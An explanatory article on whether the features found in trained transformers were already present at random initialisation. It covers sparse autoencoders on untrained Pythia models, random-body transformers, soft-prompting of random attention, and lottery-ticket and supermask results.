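# What Training Does to the Features of a Randomly Initialised Transformer

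## Features, random weights and what training could do to them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. How it processes text depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network predicts text well. Researchers find that a trained transformer's internal activity carries recognisable properties of the text, called features, such as whether a word is a plural noun. But the internal activity of a network with random weights also depends on the text. A feature found after training may therefore have been present from the start, have developed from a slight initial tendency, or have had no identifiable precursor.

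### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

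Two kinds of component add vectors to the stream. One kind, the attention head, moves information from one position to another. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector for that token and each one before it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. This is how information about "three" can reach the position of "dogs".

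A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's input weights as a pattern detector. The network multiplies the stream by those weights and applies a nonlinear function to get the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. If the input weights happen to match the streams of plural nouns, the neuron is active on plural nouns and adds the same vector each time.

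### Random weights, training steps and seeds

Before training, a program draws each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero, using no information about language. Engineers choose little more than the curve's standard deviation, which *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) varies. Very large models start this way too. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations, with a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of the model's width. This starting state of the network is called its initialisation, or step 0.

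Training then runs the network on a batch of text and computes a loss, which is large when the network gave the true next token a low probability. The gradient of the loss states, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small increase in that weight. One training step moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. (Most language models use an optimiser called Adam, which also rescales the step for each weight.)

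The gradient depends on the current weights, so the random initial weights affect training from the first step. By the chain rule, the gradient on an MLP neuron's input weights is proportional to how far the neuron's output vector points in a direction that would change the loss. At step 0 that output vector is random, so two neurons that both respond slightly more to plural nouns can receive quite different updates, even opposite ones.

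A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some step. Most laboratories publish only the last one, which is why much of the work on this question uses Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text in the same order. Each run lasts 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each and has 154 checkpoints: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. The first release had no step 0. The team added it when they retrained the models, partly to give others easy access to the random weights. The suite is old for the field but still in use, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows ten of its 410-million-parameter models from step 0.

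The examples below use the 160-million-parameter model. It has 12 layers, a stream 768 numbers wide, and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes the code that was later used to train Pythia, and its formula gives most of the model's weights a starting standard deviation of about 0.023.

Computers produce "random" numbers from a seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. In training, the weight seed sets the initial weights and the data seed sets the order of the training text. To find out what the initial weights contribute, a researcher has to vary the weight seed and keep the data seed fixed, but runs that do this are hard to find. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the suite, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. In those runs, a single seed number sets both the initial weights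 and the data order. If two runs end with different features, a researcher cannot tell which of the two caused the difference.

For the 160-million-parameter model only, EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection also includes three runs that change just the weight seed and three that change just the data seed. Together with the original run, each set gives four models that differ in a single seed. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new data seed produces sequences that no other run contains.

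### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

There is no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three and lean towards the last: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. All three are awkward for a study of untrained networks. Under the first, a random network has every feature that can be computed from it. The second leaves out properties that a network uses but people have no word for. The third depends on what networks come to represent through training, which is the question being studied. We therefore use a more neutral definition here: a feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, usually as a direction.

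If the plural-noun feature is represented as a direction, it corresponds to a vector v with as many dimensions as the residual stream. The stream contains a sizeable multiple of v when the token is a plural noun and little or none otherwise. Several features can be present at once, in which case the stream is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes this limit for networks, where the feature vectors can all be at right angles until the number of features exceeds the network's width, and then some must overlap. Representing more features than the network has dimensions is called superposition. It can work because high-dimensional spaces hold an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. Two random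 directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in size, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. For example, five features in a plane can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, its neighbours appear to be active at about 0.31 of full strength. If each feature is rarely active, few are active at the same time, and a nonlinearity can filter out most of this interference.

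Superposition makes features hard to find, and the residual stream adds a difficulty of its own. Its axes have no special standing: one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix connected to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Inspecting the stream one coordinate at a time is therefore not much use. The common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on activations collected from the first. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the basic version, which has an encoder, a decoder and a loss. For an activation vector z these are:

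h = ReLU(E z + b)

ẑ = D h + c

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α ‖h‖₁

The encoder computes h = ReLU(Ez + b), where E is a matrix, b is a constant vector and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The vector h has far more entries than z. The decoder reconstructs the activation as ẑ = Dh + c, where D is a matrix and c is another constant vector. Each column of D is a direction in the space of z, and Dh is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of h. The columns together form the dictionary.

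The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. The balance between the two depends on α, and a larger α leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained early SAEs of this kind on two Pythia models. One dictionary entry they describe is active on only some apostrophes, while other entries cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

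This loss has no term for meaning or for whether the transformer has been trained. Researchers can fit a dictionary to activations from step 0 or step 143,000, and they will get a list of directions either way. Each direction an SAE returns is therefore best called a candidate feature until a further test supports it.

### Four things training could do to a feature

Suppose the 160-million-parameter model ends training with a clean detector of plural nouns in its fourth layer. Both the detector and its four possible histories are hypothetical.

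In the first case, a direction in the fourth layer already separates "dogs", "houses" and "children" from other tokens at step 0, and at step 143,000 the network still encodes a feature that is active on the same tokens. This is *persistence*, meaning that a feature readable at step 0 is still encoded after training, with the same activation pattern. Persistence doesn't require the network to use the feature, either at step 0 or after training.

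*Change* means that a feature survives training but its direction, its activation pattern or its carrier (the neuron or attention head that computes it) differs afterwards. For example, a plural detector might respond to only a few hundred common plurals at step 0 and to rare and irregular ones as well by the end. Or it might respond to the same tokens throughout, but neuron 210 computes it at first and neuron 1,900 computes it at the end.

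Under *selection*, several candidates exist at step 0, and measurable differences between them determine which ones grow. Suppose twenty of the layer's 3,072 neurons are slightly more active on plural nouns than on other words. None is a plural-noun detector yet, but one has a stronger tendency than the rest. That neuron becomes the detector, and the other nineteen end up responding to other things. For this to count as selection, the initial differences must cause the outcome, not just correlate with it. If the strongest neuron had swapped starting tendencies with the second strongest, the second should have become the detector instead. Selection resembles the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that random networks contain sparse subnetworks that train well alone.

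The remaining case is *formation*, in which a feature appears during training although nothing measurable at step 0 predicts it better than chance. Neuron 1,402 becomes the plural detector, but its response to plurals, the size of its weights and its output vector did not set it apart at step 0. Using these measurements to guess which neuron in the layer would become the detector works no better than guessing at random, which is right once in 3,072 times.

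The initial weights still matter in cases of formation. Repeating the run with both seeds unchanged would produce the same detector in the same neuron, apart from small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers, so step 0 and the data determine the result. But the definition of formation concerns what could be predicted from measurements at step 0, without running the training. A claim of formation therefore depends on how thorough the search for predictors was. If someone later finds a quantity that singles out neuron 1,402 in advance, the case will no longer count as formation.

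All four outcomes can occur in one network, for different features. The plural detector might come about by selection while a feature for the identity of the current token persists and a feature for text inside quotation marks forms. The question of whether training keeps the initial features or builds new ones therefore has no single answer for a whole model, and it makes more sense to ask what proportion of features has each outcome. Some initial features may also disappear. The four outcomes do not cover these, since they describe the histories of features that exist at the end of training.

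Whether a feature counts as persisting through training can depend on which of its properties one tracks. Its activation pattern (the inputs on which it is active), its direction and its carrier can change independently of one another. The direction can turn through a large angle without affecting the pattern, and such a turn may mean very little by itself, because one can rotate the entire residual stream without altering the model's behaviour. A neuron can also keep its output vector but become active on "they" and "these" as well as on plural nouns. A claim that a feature persisted or changed therefore needs to name the property it is about. The choice of tool partly determines which property is tracked. For example, a crosscoder, which is an SAE with one shared set of feature activations and a separate decoder for each checkpoint, tracks the activation pattern and lets the direction change.

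The answer has two practical consequences for interpretability, the attempt to work out what networks compute from their internal activity. If selection is common, researchers could predict some of a model's final features from its first checkpoints, and perhaps shape them while that is still easy; if formation is common, they would have to wait for the features to form. And if much of what an SAE finds in a trained model was already readable at step 0, then finding it after training is weak evidence that the SAE has picked up a computation the model learned.

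## What an untrained transformer already represents

An SAE returns a dictionary for any network, so the useful test is whether the dictionaries of trained and untrained networks differ. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran that test on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). The dictionaries from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones on the usual quality measures. Other experiments have found large differences, and most of the disagreement is due to what each experiment counted as a feature.

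### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model, including the ordinary trained model and the model at step 0. They made two more versions by replacing each of the trained model's weight matrices with normally distributed random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the matrix. One of these has random embeddings too, while the other keeps the trained embeddings and output matrix.

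The fifth version, a control, keeps all the trained layers but replaces a token's embedding with a fresh random vector each time the token occurs. The vectors for "dogs" at two different positions are then unrelated, so nothing in the activations can depend consistently on the text.

Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 32 active entries and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the stream, or 49,152 entries for the 160-million-parameter model. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text. These dictionaries are too large to read by hand, so they sampled 100 entries from each and scored them with an automated method called fuzzing. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, first reads passages on which an entry is strongly active and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. It then gets passages in which special characters mark certain tokens, but the entry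 was active on the marked tokens in only some of them. The language model uses the explanation to identify the correctly marked passages. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version, step 0 and both re-randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. At 70 million parameters, the random versions scored relatively low, but their gap to the trained model narrowed as model size increased. The SAEs also reconstructed the control's activations much less accurately than those of the other four versions.

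The re-randomised versions, which do not occur at any point in training, resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did. The difference was most visible in the total size of the SAE's activations in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that the scale of the weights is responsible, since re-randomising preserves the trained scale and step 0 has a different one.

The results held up when the team trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active entries on the 160-million-parameter model. One check suggests that fuzzing is an easy test. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with dictionaries only twice the width of the residual stream and four active entries reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs, but had similar fuzzing scores.

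### Features for single tokens

Heap and colleagues also printed a few randomly chosen entries with the passages that activate them most. At step 0 of the largest model, an entry in layer 12 is active on the token "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. An entry in layer 4 is active on "papers", whether the word refers to sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. Both entries evidently track the token regardless of its meaning. The automated explanations make such entries sound richer than they are. For example, the explanation for "trainers" lists nouns for "people who train others", then units of measurement and abbreviations.

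Trained models also have single-token entries, such as one for "Security" in layer 0. But an entry in layer 8 of the trained model is active on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues used the entropy of an entry's activation over tokens. They added up the entry's activation on each distinct token across its top passages and divided by the total, which gives each token t a share p(t). The entropy is then

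H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

An entry that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits.

In trained models, the entropy rises with depth, as expected if later layers combine information from several words. In the random versions, it is lower and does not rise in this way. Entropy therefore separates trained from random transformers, which the fuzzing score fails to do.

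High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, though, because the control has the highest entropy, with entries that are active on many unrelated tokens. The trained model differs in having some entries with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score. These entries are active on many different tokens, and a short explanation still predicts which ones. In the random models, entries that cover more tokens tend to have worse explanations.

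A transformer's initialisation makes single-token features almost inevitable. At step 0 every token has its own random embedding, so every occurrence of "papers" puts the same vector into the residual stream. The layers add their outputs to this vector without erasing it. Pythia's vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens and only one appears at each position, so the embeddings form a large set of nearly perpendicular directions, very few of which are active at a time. An SAE is designed to recover this kind of structure, and even the SAE dictionary for the 160-million-parameter model has nearly one entry per token. Token identity is therefore readable at step 0 without any knowledge of language in the weights.

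### Do random layers preserve sparse structure or create it?

The embeddings explain the input to the first layer, but Heap and colleagues also found readable entries deep in random networks. They suggest that random layers might preserve the sparse structure of their input, or might amplify it and even introduce some where there was none.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose an activation x is a combination of a few active features, x = Dz + noise, where z lists the feature strengths (mostly near zero) and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

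Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The strengths z stay the same, but the directions change from the columns of D to those of WD. Training an SAE on Wx is therefore the same kind of problem as before, provided that W doesn't make the directions too similar.

This argument leaves out the nonlinear functions in real layers, so Heap and colleagues built a toy case with 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and passed the data through a small random MLP. They knew the true features of the input but not of the output, so they instead measured how sparse an SAE could be while still explaining a given share of the variance. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread.

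The SAEs could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise before the MLP, but the gap was small after it because the output looked fairly sparse for both inputs. Real word vectors and their Gaussian counterparts also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random MLP. This favours the second hypothesis, at least for sparsity, so an SAE's success on a layer is weak evidence that the layer's input had discrete features.

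Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect dominates in full transformers. Sparsity created from noise could help explain the good reconstruction, but it can't explain the good fuzzing scores by itself, because an explanation only works if the entry responds consistently to something in the text. That consistency comes from the embeddings, and the layers can carry it upwards just by preserving it.

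### Tests that untrained transformers fail

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) compares trained and random weights in a setting where the interesting features are known in advance. It uses two transformers trained on records of chess and Othello games, which list the moves but never show the board. The trained models still encode where the pieces are. The paper tests whether an SAE's dictionary contains entries for facts like "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts, one for each of the twelve types of piece on each of the 64 squares.

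The coverage score is the average grade of the dictionary's best detector for each such fact, where grades run from 0 to 1 and count both false alarms and misses. For chess it was 0.48 with trained weights and 0.11 with random ones; for Othello, 0.52 and 0.27. A stricter score measures how much of the whole board can be rebuilt from the dictionary's most precise detectors. For chess it was 0.85 with trained weights and 0.01 with random ones; for Othello, 0.95 and 0.08.

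Heap and colleagues attribute this contrast to the data. They argue that a concept in language is usually rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare. Another, simpler reason is that the positions of the pieces depend on the whole sequence of moves, so an entry for the latest token can supply only a little of that information.

*The Signs Were Always There* reports an even sharper contrast, this time for language models. In that paper, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) look at individual coordinates of the residual stream and keep only whether each number is positive or negative. They feed every token of the vocabulary to the model separately and record its signs. They then take 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, each with a hand-picked list of 50 tokens. If p is the share of a concept's tokens that are positive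 on some coordinate, and q the share among the rest of the vocabulary, the coordinate scores

(1 + |p − q|) / 2

A concept counts as discoverable if some coordinate reaches 0.75. All 175 concepts were discoverable in the trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B. In the trained Mistral 7B, 168 of the 171 concepts that its vocabulary could express were discoverable.

Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the procedure with random weights in the same three architectures. Of the 175 concepts, 11 were discoverable in Mistral and none in Qwen or Gemma. The average best score was 0.61 for Qwen, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.68 for Mistral. Picking the best of several thousand coordinates produces a fairly high score by luck alone. Random sets of 50 tokens reached about 0.63 to 0.65 in the trained models, so the Qwen and Gemma scores are no better than chance.

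Mistral is slightly above that level. Nalagatla and colleagues think this is because similarity between its input embeddings survives the random layers, and that the effect is stronger because Mistral's vocabulary is small. Chance could also explain it. If the small vocabulary leaves some concepts with only twelve usable tokens, we would expect all twelve to have the same sign on about two of Mistral's 4,096 coordinates by chance, which is enough to reach 0.75. The control used only one random seed, so it can't show which explanation is right.

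The authors conclude that the clean features SAEs find in untrained models have no counterpart in their own method. The two results are compatible because fuzzing starts from a direction and accepts any description that fits it, whereas the tests of board positions and concepts start from a property researchers chose beforehand and look for a direction that matches. An untrained transformer does well on fuzzing because a description like "active on the token 'papers'" fits very well. It does badly on the other tests when the property groups many tokens together or depends on their order. At step 0, the embeddings of "dog" and "cat" are independent random vectors, no more similar than those of "dog" and "seven", so there is no reason to expect a coordinate to have similar values for different animals.

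The concept test reads the coordinates one at a time, so it could miss a feature that lies at an angle to the axes. This is unlikely for a concept like "animals" in an untrained model because the embeddings are independent, so a direction that happened to fit some animals would be no more likely to fit the others.

One earlier result is harder to reconcile with the findings of Heap and colleagues, because it came from the same general kind of score. As they note, auto-interpretability did separate random from trained weights in a one-layer transformer. The random model in that experiment also had many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of its other features. Heap and colleagues see this as consistent with their own smallest models, whose random versions scored relatively low. They suggest that the larger dictionaries of larger models allow more specific features,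 which are easier to explain. That is plausible, but the metrics barely changed when they varied the dictionary size on the 160-million-parameter model, so dictionary size may not be the whole explanation.

### Computing with random layers

An untrained language model is useless at predicting text, and any preference it has for certain tokens is accidental. Its layers may still compute something useful if they get suitable inputs. Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* by freezing all the attention and MLP layers at their random initial values. They trained only the output matrix and the embeddings, which include a vector for each position in the sequence. For the first task below, they trained about 204,000 parameters and kept 25 million frozen.

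The networks had four main tasks. In modular addition, they had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, they read up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then had to return the value that followed a given marker. The other two tasks were adding ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy of two-layer networks over ten runs.

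| Task | Random body, width 1,024 | Random body, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random body solved every task. Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained network's score of 92.3% to imperfect training settings. In the haystack task, the frozen attention heads behaved like the induction heads of trained models, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the same token earlier. A head in the first layer linked each value to the marker before it, and a head in the second layer used that link to find the answer.

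Training only the output matrix, with the embeddings left random, amounts to reading the answer off an untrained network's activations with a linear map. This fitted 48% of the training cases in modular addition, but it got only 0.4% of the test cases right there and 18% in the haystack task. So a linear map could not reliably read the answers from the activations at step 0, and the network computed them only after training had changed the embeddings.

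Embedding-only training also has clear limits:

- **Memorisation.** Asked to store 262,144 arbitrary associations at width 128, a fully trained network recalled 81% and one with a random body 4.5%. Per trained parameter, that is 2.9 bits against 0.4.
- **Language.** On a collection of simple children's stories, a random body of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, where full training achieved 1.35. A fully trained network of width 32 did about as well as the random one with less than a tenth as many trained parameters. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense, and going from two layers to four didn't improve the loss.
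- **Imitating another network.** Zhong and Andreas also trained the embeddings of a 512-wide random transformer to reproduce the outputs of smaller random transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the target went from 12 to 16 to 32.

The last result fits their explanation, which they call subspace selection. A wide network contains many low-dimensional subspaces, and the frozen layers compute something different in each. Training the embeddings confines the activations to a subspace where the computation happens to be useful. This works for tasks that need only a few dimensions, and their construction for modular addition needs only six.

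Modular addition shows how it can work. Training can place the numbers 0 to 198 around a circle, like hours on a clock face, and Zhong and Andreas did find circles in the trained embeddings. Averaging two such vectors, which a nearly uniform attention head does, gives a vector that points halfway between them. Its direction depends on the sum of the two numbers. The average vanishes if the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so the construction uses three circles. The random MLP neurons then respond to different directions in these planes, and the output matrix combines their responses into an answer. (Measurements on the trained networks pointed to a related algorithm that also uses circles.)

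The frozen neurons do not encode arithmetic. A neuron's activation depends on w·e, where w is its random input weights and e is the vector it receives. Suppose training adds a common component u to the embeddings of all plural nouns, and u points along w. The neuron then detects plural nouns, though its weights have not changed. If training had added u to the embeddings of verbs instead, the same neuron would detect verbs. At step 0 neither group of embeddings had a common component, so the neuron detected neither. The random body provides many nonlinear functions, and the trained embeddings determine what the inputs to those functions mean.

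Subspace selection also differs from the sparse subnetworks of the lottery ticket hypothesis because the computation is spread over the whole layer. In the modular addition network, ten well-chosen directions account for 64% of the variance after the first layer, but the ten most variable neurons account for only about 3%.

### Steering random attention with a prompt

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) go further and leave every weight untrained. They study a single attention layer with random weights, whose input is a point x preceded by a soft prompt, a series of n freely chosen vectors that need not be the embeddings of real tokens. They prove that for any reasonably smooth function f on a bounded domain, some soft prompt makes the layer's output approximate f(x) for every x.

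The proof exploits a similarity between attention and a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given n examples x₁, …, xₙ with known values y₁, …, yₙ, this method estimates f(x) by averaging the known values, giving more weight to examples close to x:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Attention also takes a weighted average of values, with weights that are exponentials of the match between query and key. It therefore suffices to choose the i-th prompt vector so that its value is yᵢ and its match with the query x is

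x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h² + β

This is the estimator's exponent without the ‖x‖² term, which cancels out because it is the same for every example. The constant β raises the weight of the whole prompt enough to make x's attention to itself negligible.

For an input of d dimensions, these conditions amount to d + 2 linear equations for each prompt vector. The equations have a solution if the layer has at least d + 2 dimensions and its weight matrices are not degenerate. Gaussian random matrices are degenerate with probability zero. Hsu and Lai extend the construction to random input and output maps. Longer prompts give better approximations. For a function on a two-dimensional surface that satisfies a Lipschitz condition (a limit on how steeply it can change), the average squared error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

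The theorem is weak evidence about what random weights contain, because it holds for almost all of them. All the information about f is in the prompt, which has to include the sampled values yᵢ and needs recomputing for each new function and each new set of weights. The random layer contributes a general ability to take weighted averages, which comes from the architecture.

Unlike both set-ups, ordinary training changes the embeddings and the layers together. It could refine computations that the random layers already make available, or overwrite them before they become useful. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the mechanisms they found develop gradually into those of fully trained models, or whether full training forms its mechanisms in an entirely different way.

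## Three senses in which random weights contain a feature

A random network can contain a plural-noun detector in three senses. The detector is *readable* if, with every weight in place, some neuron or direction already separates plural nouns from other tokens. It is *exposed* by pruning if the remaining weights compute it after the right ones are set to zero. It is *reachable* if a change to the weights can produce it and is so small that the network responds to it linearly.

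SAEs and concept tests measure readability. At step 0, the identity of the current token is readable, but the positions of chess pieces mostly are not. Exposure and reachability are much easier to achieve. People who argue that training "just finds" what was already there often don't distinguish the three senses.

### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

Engineers have long known that they can delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, and that the sparse networks left over are hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around the second problem. Their procedure has four steps:

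1. Draw random weights θ₀ and train the network.
2. Prune the weights that are smallest after training. This gives a mask m, with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to delete.
3. Rewind each surviving weight to its value in θ₀.
4. Train the sparse network again with the mask fixed.

They usually repeated the cycle many times, pruning a little more in each round. One of their networks had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. A subnetwork with 21% of those weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Another, with 3.6% of the weights (fewer than 10,000), performed about as well as the full network.

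The lottery ticket hypothesis generalises from such cases to the claim that a dense random network contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from its original initial weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin call these subnetworks winning tickets. The initial values matter as well as the pattern of connections. When they kept the pattern but drew new random weights, the digit network fell below its original accuracy once about 21% of the weights remained. With the original values, its accuracy did not fall below that level until 2.9% remained.

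They also made a stronger claim, the lottery ticket conjecture, which says that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subset of weights during ordinary training of the full network. They called this an "untested conjecture". If it is true, dense networks would be easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets, and training would largely be a matter of selecting among them. But the mask in these experiments comes from already trained weights, so it is not a prediction made at step 0.

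Results from deeper networks soon weakened the case for the hypothesis, because at high learning rates the original procedure found tickets in them only if training began with smaller steps. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) changed the procedure for such networks, rewinding the weights to their values after a little training instead of to their initial values.

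A 2020 follow-up by the same group explained when this is necessary. Daniel Filan quotes its abstract in the comments on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2021 post by johnswentworth, the researcher John Wentworth. The explanation uses a test called linear mode connectivity. Copy a network at some step, train the two copies on differently ordered data, and call the final weights θ_A and θ_B. The copies are linearly connected if the loss stays about as low everywhere on the line between them:

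α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B, for α from 0 to 1

The group found that the pruned subnetworks reached full accuracy only if they were stable in this sense. On MNIST they were stable from step 0. In ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two large image classifiers, they became stable only after some early training, so the tickets in those networks did not exist at initialisation, at least under the usual training method. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) reports that large networks can be rewound to step 0 if the training method itself is stable under the test.

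### Masks in place of training

A supermask makes a random network perform well without training its weights. In the comments on Wentworth's post, the user Vaniver mentions an early example that reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Later masks did much better. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a random Wide ResNet-50 with a subnetwork that matches a trained, smaller ResNet-34 on the ImageNet photographs.

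That result came from an algorithm called edge-popup, which freezes the random weights and gives each one a score. The network computes its output with only the top-scoring weights. Gradient descent adjusts the scores as if there were no cut-off, so the score of a deleted weight that would have helped can rise enough for the weight to be used again.

*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing a mask. The network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The paper tested every masked network with its weights at their initial random values.

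| Source of the mask | Weights deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 90% | 8.9% |
| SNIP | 90% | 9.5% |
| GraSP | 90% | 11.3% |
| Training, pruning and rewinding | 90% | 64.2% |
| Edge-popup | 90% | 77.7% |
| Double-scoring | 81% | 82.7% |

SNIP and GraSP score the weights at step 0 to find networks that will train well, so poor accuracy without training is unsurprising. Double-scoring is a variant of edge-popup that doesn't require choosing in advance how many weights each layer should keep.

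All the accurate masks came from prolonged optimisation, either of the weights or of the scores. A mask also has ample capacity to store what that optimisation learned, because there are roughly 2^157,000 ways to keep a tenth of this network's weights, which number about 334,000. The 64.2% for training, pruning and rewinding is especially strong evidence that the mask stores learned information, because the weights had all returned to their random values and only the mask still carried information from training.

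### Why random attention heads contain almost any head

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which generalises the supermask results, is that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that approximates a given target network without any training. Mathematicians had proved versions of it for several architectures before Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved one for attention in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*.

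The proof relies on subset sums. Keeping some of the three random weights 0.62, −0.35 and 0.18 and deleting the others gives eight possible sums. For a target of 0.44, keeping all three comes closest, at 0.45. Ten random weights between −1 and 1 have 1,024 subset sums, typically about 0.002 apart near zero, so some subset comes very close to almost any target weight of moderate size. Twenty weights have over a million sums, and the gaps shrink to a few millionths. Each extra weight doubles the number of subsets, so the number of random weights required grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

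A mask on a single random matrix can't exploit this, because it can only keep or delete each entry. But a head's query and key matrices always act together. The match between two positions depends on their product,

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_K

where d_K is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. Each entry of W_QK is a sum of d_K terms, and each term multiplies one query weight by one key weight. Masking the two matrices deletes terms from the sum, so matching a target entry becomes a subset-sum problem. If the head is wide enough, each coordinate of the residual stream can have its own block of hidden dimensions, and the choices for one entry do not disturb the others. The value and output matrices also act as a product, so the same method works for them.

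Otsuka and colleagues show that the random heads need a hidden dimension of the order of d log(H d^(3/2) / ε), where d is the width of the stream, H the number of heads and ε the permitted error. In their experiments, the error fell exponentially as they widened the heads. They extend the theorem to whole transformers without normalisation layers, but practical language models have these layers.

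Real heads are also much narrower than the theorem requires. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. So the theorem does not imply that this model's random heads contain its trained ones.

Even in a wide enough network, the theorem would be weak evidence about any particular feature, because its target is arbitrary. Depending on the mask, a researcher can find in the same random heads one that links plural nouns to their verbs, one that links them to the nearest comma, or any of countless others that serve no purpose. Christopherson and colleagues consider the existence of strong tickets settled and say the hard part is extracting them, which is the part that matters for a question about training.

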